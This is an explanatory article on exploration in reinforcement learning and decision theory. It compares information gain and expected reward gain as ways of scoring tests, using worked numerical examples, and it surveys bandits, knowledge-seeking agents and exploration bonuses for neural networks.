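# Information gain and expected reward gain as reasons to explore, and why both can leave hypotheses untested

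## Acting while unsure which hypothesis is true

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring), exploration means choosing an action at least partly to learn from its result. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. An agent (a person, firm or program) has to trade the two off because its evidence comes from its own actions. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to one treatment but never how the same patient would have responded to another. An agent that only exploits may never collect the evidence that would change its choice, but if it only explores, it learns a lot and earns little reward.

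### Beliefs, evidence and entropy

Much of the theory describes the agent's uncertainty with probabilities. An unknown fact about the world, called the hidden parameter, determines how the world responds to the agent's actions. Each possible value of this parameter is a hypothesis, and the agent's belief is a probability distribution over the hypotheses. The belief before an observation is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior.

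Bayes' rule leads from prior to posterior. For a hypothesis h, an action u and an observed result o,

P(h | o, u) = P(h) × P(o | h, u) / P(o | u),

where P(o | u) is the average of P(o | h, u) over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. A hypothesis gains probability if it made the result more likely than the belief as a whole did, and loses probability if it made the result less likely. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, who write the rule for an agent exploring an unknown environment, point out that merely choosing an action teaches the agent nothing. The belief moves only when the result comes in, and then only if the hypotheses disagree about how likely that result was. An action whose outcome has different probabilities under a hypothesis and its rivals is a test of that hypothesis.

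Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 to three hypotheses, A, B and C. It must make one final decision, a, b or c, and it receives the payoff only afterwards, too late to inform any choice.

| Decision | Payoff if A (0.55) | Payoff if B (0.40) | Payoff if C (0.05) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.91 |
| b | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.895 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.30 |

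The last column sums each option's payoffs, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. For a, the sum is 0.55 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.91. An agent that has to decide on its prior alone therefore picks a, which scores slightly higher than b and much higher than c, even though c's payoff would be six times that of any other option if C were true.

The agent may be able to run a test before it decides. Test X reveals whether A is true, and test Y reveals whether C is true, both without error. If X comes back negative, the probability of A falls to zero by Bayes' rule. B and C keep their eight-to-one ratio, so their probabilities rise to 0.889 and 0.111. A negative result from Y, which the agent expects with probability 0.95, rules out C and leaves A at 0.579 and B at 0.421.

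Entropy puts a number on how uncertain a belief is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in units of bits. A belief that is certain of one hypothesis has an entropy of zero, and a belief split evenly between two hypotheses has an entropy of one bit. For A, B and C the three terms are 0.474, 0.529 and 0.216, which add up to 1.219 bits, against a maximum of 1.585 for three equally likely hypotheses. The payoffs appear nowhere in this calculation. If decision c paid six million under C instead of six, the entropy would still be 1.219 bits.

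### Repeated choice, discounting and regret

Most agents choose more than once, and the simplest model of repeated choice is the multi-armed bandit. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that the name comes from slot machines, which take their players' money. The player faces several arms, each with an unknown average payoff, pulls one per round, and sees only that arm's payoff. A hypothesis here is one possible list of averages. Sometimes pulling one arm also gives information about another. For example, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes two arms whose averages add up to a known total, so pulling either arm teaches the player about both.

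In a bandit, the same arms are available every round, whatever the player did before. A Markov decision process drops that restriction. Each action brings a reward and moves the world to a new state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A hypothesis is one candidate set of these probabilities. Exploration is harder here because the agent may have to pass through several states where it learns little to reach one where it can learn something. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) notes that each action controls both what the agent sees immediately and what it can see later. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given what it has seen so far.

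When the choices never end, theorists usually discount future rewards. They multiply the reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the sum. This keeps the total finite and puts more weight on early rewards. In Murphy's illustration, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ at 0, the agent is myopic and maximises only the next reward. Discounting matters for exploration because a test usually reduces reward now, while any gain from it comes later.

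The usual measure of such an agent's performance is regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. In a bandit whose best arm pays v* on average, regret over T rounds is the sum of v* minus the average payoff of the arm the agent pulled in each round. How regret grows matters most, because the average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but stays steady if regret grows in proportion to T.

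The same measure works for a single decision. An agent that picks *a* without testing loses nothing if A is true, 0.1 if B is true and 6 if C is true. Its expected loss under the prior is 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from C, which the agent thinks has a one in twenty chance of being true.

### Three things that "exploring a hypothesis" can mean

Researchers use the word for quite different achievements, and an agent can manage one of them without the others.

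An agent can explore a hypothesis by taking the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true. Exploring C, for example, means choosing c. Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, explores this way. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and acts for the moment as though that hypothesis were true. With the prior above, it would choose c one time in twenty.

The agent can also explore a hypothesis by collecting evidence that could distinguish it from its rivals. Test Y does this for C, and the agent can run it without going near decision c. Conversely, an agent can act forever without collecting any such evidence. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who quotes a price to each customer in turn and sees only whether the customer buys. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example,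 the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a chance of one half, so a seller who always charges 1 will never learn which curve is correct, however many customers come.

Even a sensible seller can end up charging 1. If it gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds, the price that maximises its expected revenue from the next customer is exactly 1. It charges 1, learns nothing, keeps the same beliefs, and charges 1 again. The best price is about 0.78 if the first curve is correct and about 1.33 if the second is, so the seller loses about 8 per cent of its possible revenue in the first case and 6 per cent in the second.

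In the most demanding sense, learning means becoming able to predict what would follow from actions the agent never takes. An agent may be unable to do this even if it accurately predicts the results of the actions it does take. Leike (2016) observes in *Exploration Potential* that an agent's value estimates for the policy it follows can become accurate in the long run while its estimates for other policies, including the best one, stay wrong.

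Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, turn this sense into a formal standard. One policy explores at least as well as another if a randomised procedure can use the first policy's records to reproduce the records the second would have collected. The same procedure must work in every possible world, without information about which world is actual, and must become arbitrarily accurate given enough time.

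Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must choose either inspection or play, and it can never switch. If it inspects, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays dark from then on. If it plays, the display stays active and responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a random rule that the agent already knows. The alarm is audible in both modes. Because the agent knows the rule, it can choose inspection and still simulate the display. If it chooses play, it can't make up for the skipped inspection, because silence of any length is consistent with both a late alarm and no alarm. Any method of guessing between them will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases. The agent that plays therefore explores less, even though it sees far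 more variety.

### Committing, and dropping a hypothesis that nothing has refuted

An agent commits when it settles on a way of acting that yields no further evidence against its chosen hypothesis. Some agents do so by design. Foster and Rakhlin describe an algorithm called explore-then-commit, which tries all the arms equally for a fixed number of rounds and then always pulls the one that looked best. An agent can also commit without planning to, because the action it now prefers happens to teach it nothing about the alternatives.

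In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, arm 1 always returns a reward of one half, while arm 2 returns 1 with probability three-quarters and otherwise 0, so arm 2 is better on average. A greedy player tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. In a quarter of all runs, the single trial of arm 2 returns 0. The player then pulls arm 1 forever, because arm 1's average stays at one half and arm 2's stays at 0. It loses an average of a quarter of a unit per round, so its regret grows in proportion to time. This is a lock-out, in which the agent permanently stops taking the best action.

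That run did not refute the hypothesis that arm 2 is good, since an arm that pays three-quarters of the time returns 0 on one pull in four. Suppose the player initially thought it equally likely that arm 2 pays with probability three-quarters, which is the truth, or one-quarter. After one zero, Bayes' rule gives the true hypothesis a probability of 0.25. Arm 2 now has an expected payoff of 0.375, below the sure one half from arm 1. A player that looks only at the next payoff therefore stays with arm 1, gets no further evidence about arm 2, and never revises the true hypothesis's probability of 0.25.

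Slivkins and colleagues identify the general pattern behind such failures. They call a false hypothesis a decoy if the arm it predicts to be best pays as much as predicted, but less than the arm that is actually best. A player who keeps choosing that arm sees no evidence against the hypothesis. For bandits with finitely many hypotheses, they prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy player who starts with one sample of each arm has some chance of staying on a decoy's arm forever. That chance may be very small, but it is enough to make expected regret grow in proportion to time. If no decoy exists, regret grows only logarithmically.

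Even an agent that plans ahead may never learn which hypothesis is true. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its expected total reward under its own belief, counting everything it may learn later. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows that when such an agent discounts the future, its beliefs eventually converge, but not necessarily to the correct value, and in some cases the optimal strategy leaves learning incomplete. Discounting matters in results of this kind. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, the Gittins index rule (the standard solution for discounted bandits) can leave learning incomplete only in the discounted setting, and a 1981 proof by Kelly shows that its undiscounted counterpart learns completely. Committing early is therefore not always a mistake given what the agent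 believes. In the three-hypothesis example, an agent that picks a without testing C may be acting sensibly if testing gives up enough reward, but it will still lose 6 if C is true.

The Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute. Murphy calls the general problem of planning with a hidden state "wildly intractable", and *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that most planning algorithms that aim at the Bayes-optimal policy rely on heuristics or approximations because of the computation involved. Two simpler rules score each action by what the agent expects to gain from seeing its result. The information-gain rule favours the action whose result the agent expects to reduce the entropy of its belief the most. The expected-reward-gain rule favours the action whose result the agent expects to raise the reward of its best available decision the most.

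## Scoring actions by information gain

Information gain, the expected fall in entropy, goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 as a measure of how much an experiment can teach. To compute it for an action, the agent goes through every result the action could produce, works out the posterior that would follow from each, and averages the entropies of those posteriors, weighted by how probable it thinks each result is. It then subtracts the average from its present entropy:

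IG(u) = H(P(h)) − Σₒ P(o | u) × H(P(h | o, u)).

In the three-hypothesis example, the current entropy is 1.219 bits. Test X has a 0.55 probability of confirming A, which would leave no uncertainty. Otherwise it rules A out, leaving B at 0.889 and C at 0.111, with an entropy of 0.503 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.45 × 0.503 = 0.226 bits, so X scores 1.219 − 0.226 = 0.993 bits. Test Y has a 0.05 probability of confirming C. Otherwise it rules C out, leaving A at 0.579 and B at 0.421, with an entropy of 0.982 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.95 × 0.982 = 0.933 bits, so Y scores 0.286 bits.

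An agent following the information-gain rule therefore runs X first. A test with two possible results can score at most one bit, and X comes close because it splits the probability almost in half. Y scores lower because the agent is already 95 per cent sure how it will turn out.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

There is another natural way to measure what a result taught the agent, which is to ask how far the belief moved. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from prior to posterior does this. It averages log₂ [P(h | o, u) / P(h)] over the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, and equals zero only if the belief stayed where it was. For a single result, it usually differs from the fall in entropy:

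| Test and result | Probability | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: A is true | 0.55 | 1.219 | 0.863 |
| X: A is false | 0.45 | 0.716 | 1.152 |
| *X, on average* | | *0.993* | *0.993* |
| Y: C is true | 0.05 | 1.219 | 4.322 |
| Y: C is false | 0.95 | 0.237 | 0.074 |
| *Y, on average* | | *0.286* | *0.286* |

The averages agree because the possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the results that lead to them, average out to the prior. (After X, the probability of A is 1 with chance 0.55 and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.55.) The prior's entropy, −Σₕ P(h) log₂ P(h), is therefore the same number as −Σₒ P(o | u) Σₕ P(h | o, u) log₂ P(h). Subtracting the average posterior entropy from this leaves

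IG(u) = Σₒ P(o | u) Σₕ P(h | o, u) log₂ [P(h | o, u) / P(h)],

which is the expected KL divergence. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), a survey, uses the name Bayesian surprise for the divergence and notes that the equality holds for learners that compute their posteriors exactly.

One more substitution gives the most useful form. By Bayes' rule, P(h | o, u) / P(h) equals P(o | h, u) / P(o | u), so

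IG(u) = H(o | u) − Σₕ P(h) × H(o | h, u).

The first term is the entropy of the agent's overall forecast of the result. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is the mutual information between the hidden parameter and the observation. For X, each hypothesis determines the result, so the second term is zero and the score is the entropy of a forecast with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45.

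Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the hypotheses the agent still considers possible assign the same probabilities to the possible results. This is the case for the seller who charges a price of 1. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which applies the score to language models that look up documents, cautions that the guarantee assumes consistent Bayesian updating. Language models don't do this perfectly, so the gain they actually achieve can differ from the theory.

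Even for an agent that updates perfectly, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the agent gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and runs a test that is right nine times in ten. If the test favours the less likely hypothesis, both probabilities become 0.5 and the entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit.

### Several tests in a row

Information gain adds up over a sequence of tests. If the agent runs X and then Y, it expects 0.993 bits from X and 0.226 from Y. If it runs Y first, it expects 0.286 bits from Y and 0.933 from X. Both orders total 1.219 bits, which is all of the initial entropy. A test can provide less information after another one because the information from the two partly overlaps, and a second run of X would provide none.

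Sun and colleagues stress that when the agent measures its gain by KL divergence, this additivity holds only in expectation. For example, one result moves the agent with the 0.9 to 0.1 belief to an even split, a divergence of 0.737 bits, and an opposite result moves it back, a further 0.531 bits. The two gains sum to 1.268 bits, yet the agent holds exactly the belief it started with. In a simulation with 1,000 random draws, Sun and colleagues found that the sum of the one-step divergences climbed steadily while the divergence from the original prior fluctuated far below it. Falls in entropy don't have this problem, because each one starts where the last one ended. Here they are −0.531 and +0.531 bits, which cancel.

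The more practical difficulty is that the best next test may not be part of the best sequence of tests. Suppose a robot has two steps left. It can run Y in its current room, or it can spend one step walking to another room, which gives no information, and then run X there. The one-step score is 0.286 bits for Y and zero for walking. A greedy robot therefore runs Y and has too little time left to walk to the other room and run X, so its total expected gain is 0.286 bits. A robot that plans ahead walks first and then runs X, for an expected gain of 0.993 bits.

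Sun and colleagues handle this by scoring an action on its own information gain plus the expected value of the best continuation:

q_τ(u) = IG(u) + Σₒ P(o | u) × max q_{τ−1}(u′),

where τ is the number of actions left and the maximum runs over the next action u′, judged from the belief and position that the agent would then have. They prove that an agent with a fixed lifetime maximises its expected total information by always taking the action with the highest q. The price is computation. The number of cases multiplies by the number of actions times the number of results at every step, so with four actions and ten results, looking five steps ahead already means about 100 million cases.

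Planning matters more when an agent has to move to collect data. Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, studied simulated agents that had to learn how their actions moved them between states. One world was a maze of 36 rooms, with 30 hidden transporters in its walls that all led to a single base room. An agent could collect data only about the room it was in. They found that agents restricted in this way have to coordinate their actions over time to learn efficiently.

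If an agent has no fixed lifetime, its total expected information gain can be infinite. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where the expected information from T flips grows with the logarithm of T and so has no upper limit. Discounting later gains usually solves the problem, and so does a prior with finite entropy, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. With three hypotheses the total can't be infinite, because testing can yield at most 1.219 bits.

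### Why pure noise scores zero

Suppose the agent can flip a coin that it knows is fair. The result has an entropy of one bit under the agent's overall forecast and under every hypothesis, so the information gain is zero. The agent can't predict the flip, but seeing the result wouldn't help it tell which hypothesis is true.

If the coin's bias is instead unknown, and the agent starts out considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, its forecast for the first flip is also even, with an entropy of one bit. Knowing the bias would reduce this entropy to 0.721 bits on average, so the first flip is expected to give 0.279 bits of information about the bias. After ten flips with five heads, the expected gain from the next flip is 0.058 bits, and after a hundred with fifty heads, it is 0.007 bits. The agent has less reason to keep flipping as it becomes sure that the coin is close to fair, although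 the flips are as unpredictable as before.

Many simpler exploration bonuses reward prediction error instead, on the reasoning that an agent predicts badly where it has most to learn. The best forecast for a fair coin is a one-half chance of heads, and its squared error stays at 0.25 on every flip. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the average squared error is 0.09 once the agent has learned the bias, and for a fully predictable process it falls to zero. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore ends up at the fair coin, where it can learn least. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that finds a television showing static and keeps watching it.

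A bonus for the entropy of the forecast has the same fault, because it keeps the first term of the mutual information and drops the second. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey, attributes that entropy to the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true and to the noise within each hypothesis. A deterministic world has no such noise, so an agent that seeks entropy explores properly there. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared two entropy-seeking agents with one that sought information gain, in simulation on a ten-by-ten grid. When a source of noise was available, the entropy-seeking agents stayed with it and did not explore, while the other agent explored normally.

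An agent that uses the exact score can still be drawn to noise whose statistics it hasn't yet learned. Television static with an unknown mix of colours provides information until the agent learns the mix. The attraction is temporary, but it could last a long time if the agent has a rich enough set of hypotheses about the static.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

An agent can take information gain as its only goal. Orseau proposed a first version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). It needs no teacher or rewards and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea to noisy worlds with KL-KSA, an agent that maximises expected information gain.

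Their agent works with any countable set of hypotheses, but they focus on the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including random ones. The prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction and gives less weight to environments that need longer programs to simulate them. Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI, a Bayes-optimal agent with the same kind of prior, generally does not learn to do this.

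The difference arises because an available course of action has positive information gain if the agent's hypotheses still disagree about what it would lead to, and an agent that scores actions only by information gain has no competing reason to avoid it. Orseau and colleagues also prove that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It avoids them because a trap would prevent it from learning what it doesn't yet know, not because it would lose reward.

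The proofs do not show that the agent will identify the true hypothesis. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. However long the agent waits, some hypothesis of this form, with a later date, still fits all its evidence. The agent's predictions can become accurate while false hypotheses of this kind keep a little probability.

A second result concerns how well the agent pursues its own goal, and the literature is less clear about its scope. Leike and Hutter report that the agent's expected information gain approaches the best achievable in all deterministic computable environments. Aslanides states the same theorem for environments in general. Neither version implies anything about reward, because both measure success in bits of information.

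Nobody can run this agent as defined. Leike and Hutter prove that a version that comes arbitrarily close to the best policy is limit computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Aslanides's small simulations use much smaller sets of hypotheses. In one run, an agent with a separate belief about each tile of the grid first reached the tile that dispenses rewards at step 72. At step 200, long after it had visited every reachable tile, it still had a little left to learn.

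### Approximations for neural networks

In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's model of the world is a neural network, and a hypothesis is one setting of all its weights. Computing an exact posterior over these settings is infeasible in practice. VIME, an early method published by Houthooft and colleagues in 2016, instead maintains an approximate probability distribution over the weights. It rewards the agent for each new observation by the KL divergence between the updated distribution and the previous one. Hou, An and Du (2025) write in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that methods of this type have strong theoretical support but require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images, such as the screens of Atari games.

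An approach that needs less computation is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. Each network represents one plausible hypothesis. If the networks are predicting flips of a fair coin, they all converge on a probability of one half, so their predictions stop differing even though their errors remain. Plan2Explore, a method from 2020, applies this reward to short sequences of actions that the agent imagines before it acts.

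Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, so it can pay the agent in full for testing the same thing twice, as though a second run of X were worth another 0.993 bits. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct this with a method they call conditional information gain. They start from the additivity of information gain, which requires the agent to score each step given all its past data and the earlier steps of the same imagined sequence. Their reward for step t is, in words,

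log (disagreement at step t + noise level − the part of that disagreement that earlier steps already account for).

The networks' remaining errors on past data provide the noise level. The subtraction removes most of a step's reward if that step would probe the same gap in the model as earlier steps.

This formula departs somewhat from the theory. Five networks represent only five hypotheses, and telling them apart takes at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. A single imagined observation could provide all of it and leave no reward for later steps. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by compressing the statistics of the disagreement, and they acknowledge that their objective is then no longer a formal upper bound on information gain.

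They tested the method against six other bonuses on six grid puzzles and six tasks that involved controlling simulated robots, with five runs per task and no reward for solving any of them. Five tasks included a noisy TV. In two of the grid puzzles, for example, the agent could randomly recolour the floor at any time. In a puzzle without a noisy TV, with seven rooms in a row, conditional information gain reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. The two methods use the same networks, so the gap comes from how they compute the reward. In the three noisy grid puzzles, both methods kept succeeding, while the other five bonuses dropped to almost no successes.

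Across all twelve tasks, conditional information gain had the best average score and an estimated chance above 79 per cent of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task. However, APT, a bonus for visiting varied states, solved one clean maze puzzle about twice as often. Joseph and colleagues describe both ensemble methods as immune to the distractor by construction, but Plan2Explore explored less of a robot maze when the agent could trigger random changes in the wall colours. This may be partly because the networks' predictions converge on noise only after the networks have been trained on enough of it.

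Hou and colleagues' method, learning-progress monitoring, rewards the agent for improvements in its predictions. One network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts the size of the error the first would have made before its latest update. The reward is that expected error minus the first network's actual error now, both on a logarithmic scale. Static brings no lasting reward because the first network can't keep getting better at predicting it.

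The reward is less closely tied to information gain than they suggest. They call it a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but what they prove is a lower bound. Under assumptions that include simple Gaussian noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and, given one further condition, is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. One observation could still have a higher information gain than another but a lower reward.

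The experiments are stronger evidence that the method is robust to noise than that it explores better overall. In one experiment, the agent controlled a car in a valley, and Hou and colleagues counted how many of 100 bins of position and speed it visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Bins visited without noise (%) | Bins visited with noise (%) |
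|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement between networks | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Error in imitating a fixed random network | 45.5 | 28.0 |

Learning progress had the smallest drop in score when noise was added, but without noise it ranked fifth of the seven methods tested. With noise, its lead over network disagreement was small compared with the spread across the five runs, which had a standard deviation of 14.6 points for learning progress.

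The pattern was similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 states. Learning progress covered an average of 1,348 states across three versions, compared with 1,252 for the next-best method. It covered the most states when one wall showed static (1,434) and when standing still brought up random pictures (1,340). In the version without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states did best, with 1,276. On three Atari games, each with and without noise, learning progress had the highest score in four of the six cases. It also began to score within 20 million steps in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its very rare rewards, while a popular alternative needed 50 million.

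### The case for seeking information

The main argument for the information-gain rule is that it works without a reward signal. If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, an agent that learns from reward alone gets no guidance until it finds the exit by chance, whereas information gain scores every step on the way. The rule also removes the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because an agent with no reward to collect gives up nothing by exploring. Aslanides adds that knowledge is an objective quantity, unlike an arbitrary reward. But the amount of knowledge gained depends on the choice of hypotheses and prior, sometimes greatly. For example, the agent's score for Y would more than double if it gave C a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.05.

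The other argument is that knowledge can remain useful after the task for which the agent acquired it. A model of how a building's rooms connect is useful whether the agent later has to deliver a parcel or find a way out. In Little and Sommer's simulated worlds, the agents that learned more efficiently were later better at navigating and gathering rewards. An agent that explored for one reward function might have to start again when the rewards changed.

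Both arguments are strongest when nobody yet knows what the agent will have to do. Information gain is exactly the right measure of value when the agent must report its probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. But an agent with a known task and a limited number of tests may use them on facts that make no difference to its decision.

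## Scoring actions by expected reward gain

Expected reward gain scores a test by how much it improves the decision that follows. It is the expected payoff of the best decision after the agent has seen the result, minus the expected payoff of the best decision now. Decision theorists call it the value of information. If U(d, h) is the payoff of decision d when hypothesis h is true, the score is

RG(u) = Σₒ P(o | u) × max_d Σₕ P(h | o, u) U(d, h) − max_d Σₕ P(h) U(d, h).

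In the three-hypothesis example, the second term is 0.91, the expected payoff of a. To compute the first term, the agent works out what it would decide after each possible result.

| Test and result | Probability | Best decision | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: A is true | 0.55 | a | 1 |
| X: A is false | 0.45 | b | 0.889 |
| *X, on average* | | | *0.95* |
| Y: C is true | 0.05 | c | 6 |
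| Y: C is false | 0.95 | a | 0.958 |
| *Y, on average* | | | *1.21* |

X therefore scores 0.04 and Y scores 0.30, so an agent following this rule runs Y first. X is quite likely to change the agent's decision, but only from a to b, which give nearly the same reward. Y has only a one in twenty chance of changing the decision, but when it does, the agent's reward is 6 instead of 0.

The agent gets the same scores if it scores each test by how much it lowers expected regret instead of how much it raises expected payoff. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027) proves this for decisions of this kind. A test doesn't change, on average, what an agent that knew the truth would expect to earn, so any rise in the agent's own expected payoff lowers its expected regret by the same amount. Deciding immediately has an expected regret of 0.34, which X lowers to 0.30 and Y lowers to 0.04.

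### Why a free test never scores below zero

Whatever the result, the agent can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. Its expected payoff would then be the same as without the test, and choosing the best decision for each result can only improve on that. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof along these lines in a three-page note in 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step. By Bayes' rule, P(o | u) × P(h | o, u) equals P(h) × P(o | h, u), so the first term of the score becomes

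Σₒ max_d Σₕ P(h) P(o | h, u) U(d, h).

The second term is the same expression with the maximum moved outside the sum over results:

max_d Σₒ Σₕ P(h) P(o | h, u) U(d, h).

An agent that decides after seeing the result can choose a different action for each result, so its expected reward is at least as high as if it had to decide beforehand. With test Y, choosing c after a positive result contributes 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 to the expected reward, and choosing a after a negative result contributes 0.91. The total is 1.21, compared with at most 0.91 for an agent that must choose before the test. The score is above zero unless a single decision is best after every possible result.

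As with entropy, the guarantee holds only on average. A negative result from X lowers the agent's expected reward from 0.91 to 0.889. The test still helps, because choosing a would now give an expected reward of only 0.8.

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse. A bettor could estimate the horse's chances from its jockey's identity alone or from all the relevant evidence. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both estimates are correct, and the puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that acting on more evidence has an expected payoff at least as high as acting on less. Torsell traces similar arguments back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared better and worse informed bettors over a series of bets.

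The proof assumes that the test is free and that running it does not change the rewards of the decisions. A collector who opens a bottle of wine to check its quality learns something but can no longer sell the bottle. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions. Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian reply that learning is not really free in the supposed exceptions. The proof also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that can say only that C's probability is between 0.01 and 0.2.

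### Perfect and sample information

With perfect information, the agent would know which hypothesis is true. In the example, it would then earn 1 under A, 1 under B and 6 under C, an average of 1.25, so perfect information is worth 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34. This is also the expected regret of deciding immediately. No test or series of tests can be worth more, so if every test requires giving up more than 0.34 in reward, the agent should decide at once.

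Real tests usually provide only a sample whose distribution depends on the truth. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analysed the expected value of sample information in a 1961 book, and Ronald Howard developed a general theory of information value in 1966. Suppose Y gives the right answer only nine times in ten. A positive result then raises the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.32. This makes c the best decision, with an expected payoff of 1.93, even though about two-thirds of positive results are false alarms. The score of Y falls from 0.30 to 0.18. A second independent run would raise the total score to 0.23, and many runs would bring it close to 0.30.

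### One test or a whole plan

RG(u) is a one-step score, because it assumes that the agent makes its decision immediately after seeing the result. Tuisov contrasts it with the dynamic value of a test, which assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of any later tests as well. If each test has a price in units of payoff, the value of the best plan from a belief β is

V(β) = max { D(β), max_u [ Σₒ P(o | u) V(βₒ) − price(u) ] },

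where D(β) is the expected payoff of deciding now and βₒ is the belief after result o. The agent compares stopping with every possible next test and applies the same formula to whatever belief follows.

An agent can choose different tests depending on which of the two values it uses. Suppose X and Y are again free of error, but each test run reduces the payoff by 0.05. After this deduction, the one-step score is 0.25 for Y and −0.01 for X, so the agent runs Y. If the result is negative, X would add 0.042 to the expected payoff, less than the 0.05 deduction, so the agent stops. Its expected payoff after deductions is 1.16.

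An agent that plans ahead runs X first. If A is true, which has a probability of 0.55, the agent does not need to run Y. Otherwise it runs Y, which is now worth 0.667. Its expected payoff is 1.25 − 0.05 − 0.45 × 0.05 = 1.178. X is therefore the best first test, even though it would not be worth its price if the agent had to decide immediately afterwards.

Dividing a test's value by its price is a common shortcut. Tuisov points out that this is not optimal in general either, and that the exact approach is to subtract the price, as above, or to plan within a fixed budget.

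### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient, which Frazier, Powell and Dayanik studied in 2008, applies the one-step score to a bandit in which only a final recommendation counts. The agent samples arms until its budget runs out and then recommends one. The score of sampling arm i is

KG(i) = E[maxⱼ m′ⱼ] − maxⱼ mⱼ,

where mⱼ is the agent's current estimate of arm j's average payoff and m′ⱼ is its estimate after one more sample of arm i. In each round, the agent computes this score for every arm, samples the arm with the highest score and updates its estimates. At the end, it recommends the arm with the highest estimate.

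If the arms are independent and the agent's uncertainty about each follows a normal distribution, the score has a simple formula. Let s be the standard deviation of the change that one more sample would make to arm i's estimate, and let z be the gap between that estimate and the best of the others, divided by s. Then

KG(i) = s × [φ(z) − z Φ(−z)],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Suppose the agent knows that one arm pays 10 on average. It estimates a second arm at 9, with s equal to 1, and a third at 8, with s equal to 3. The second arm scores 0.083 and the third scores 0.453. The agent samples the third arm, although it looks worst, because one sample of it is more likely to move its estimate above 10 and could move it further.

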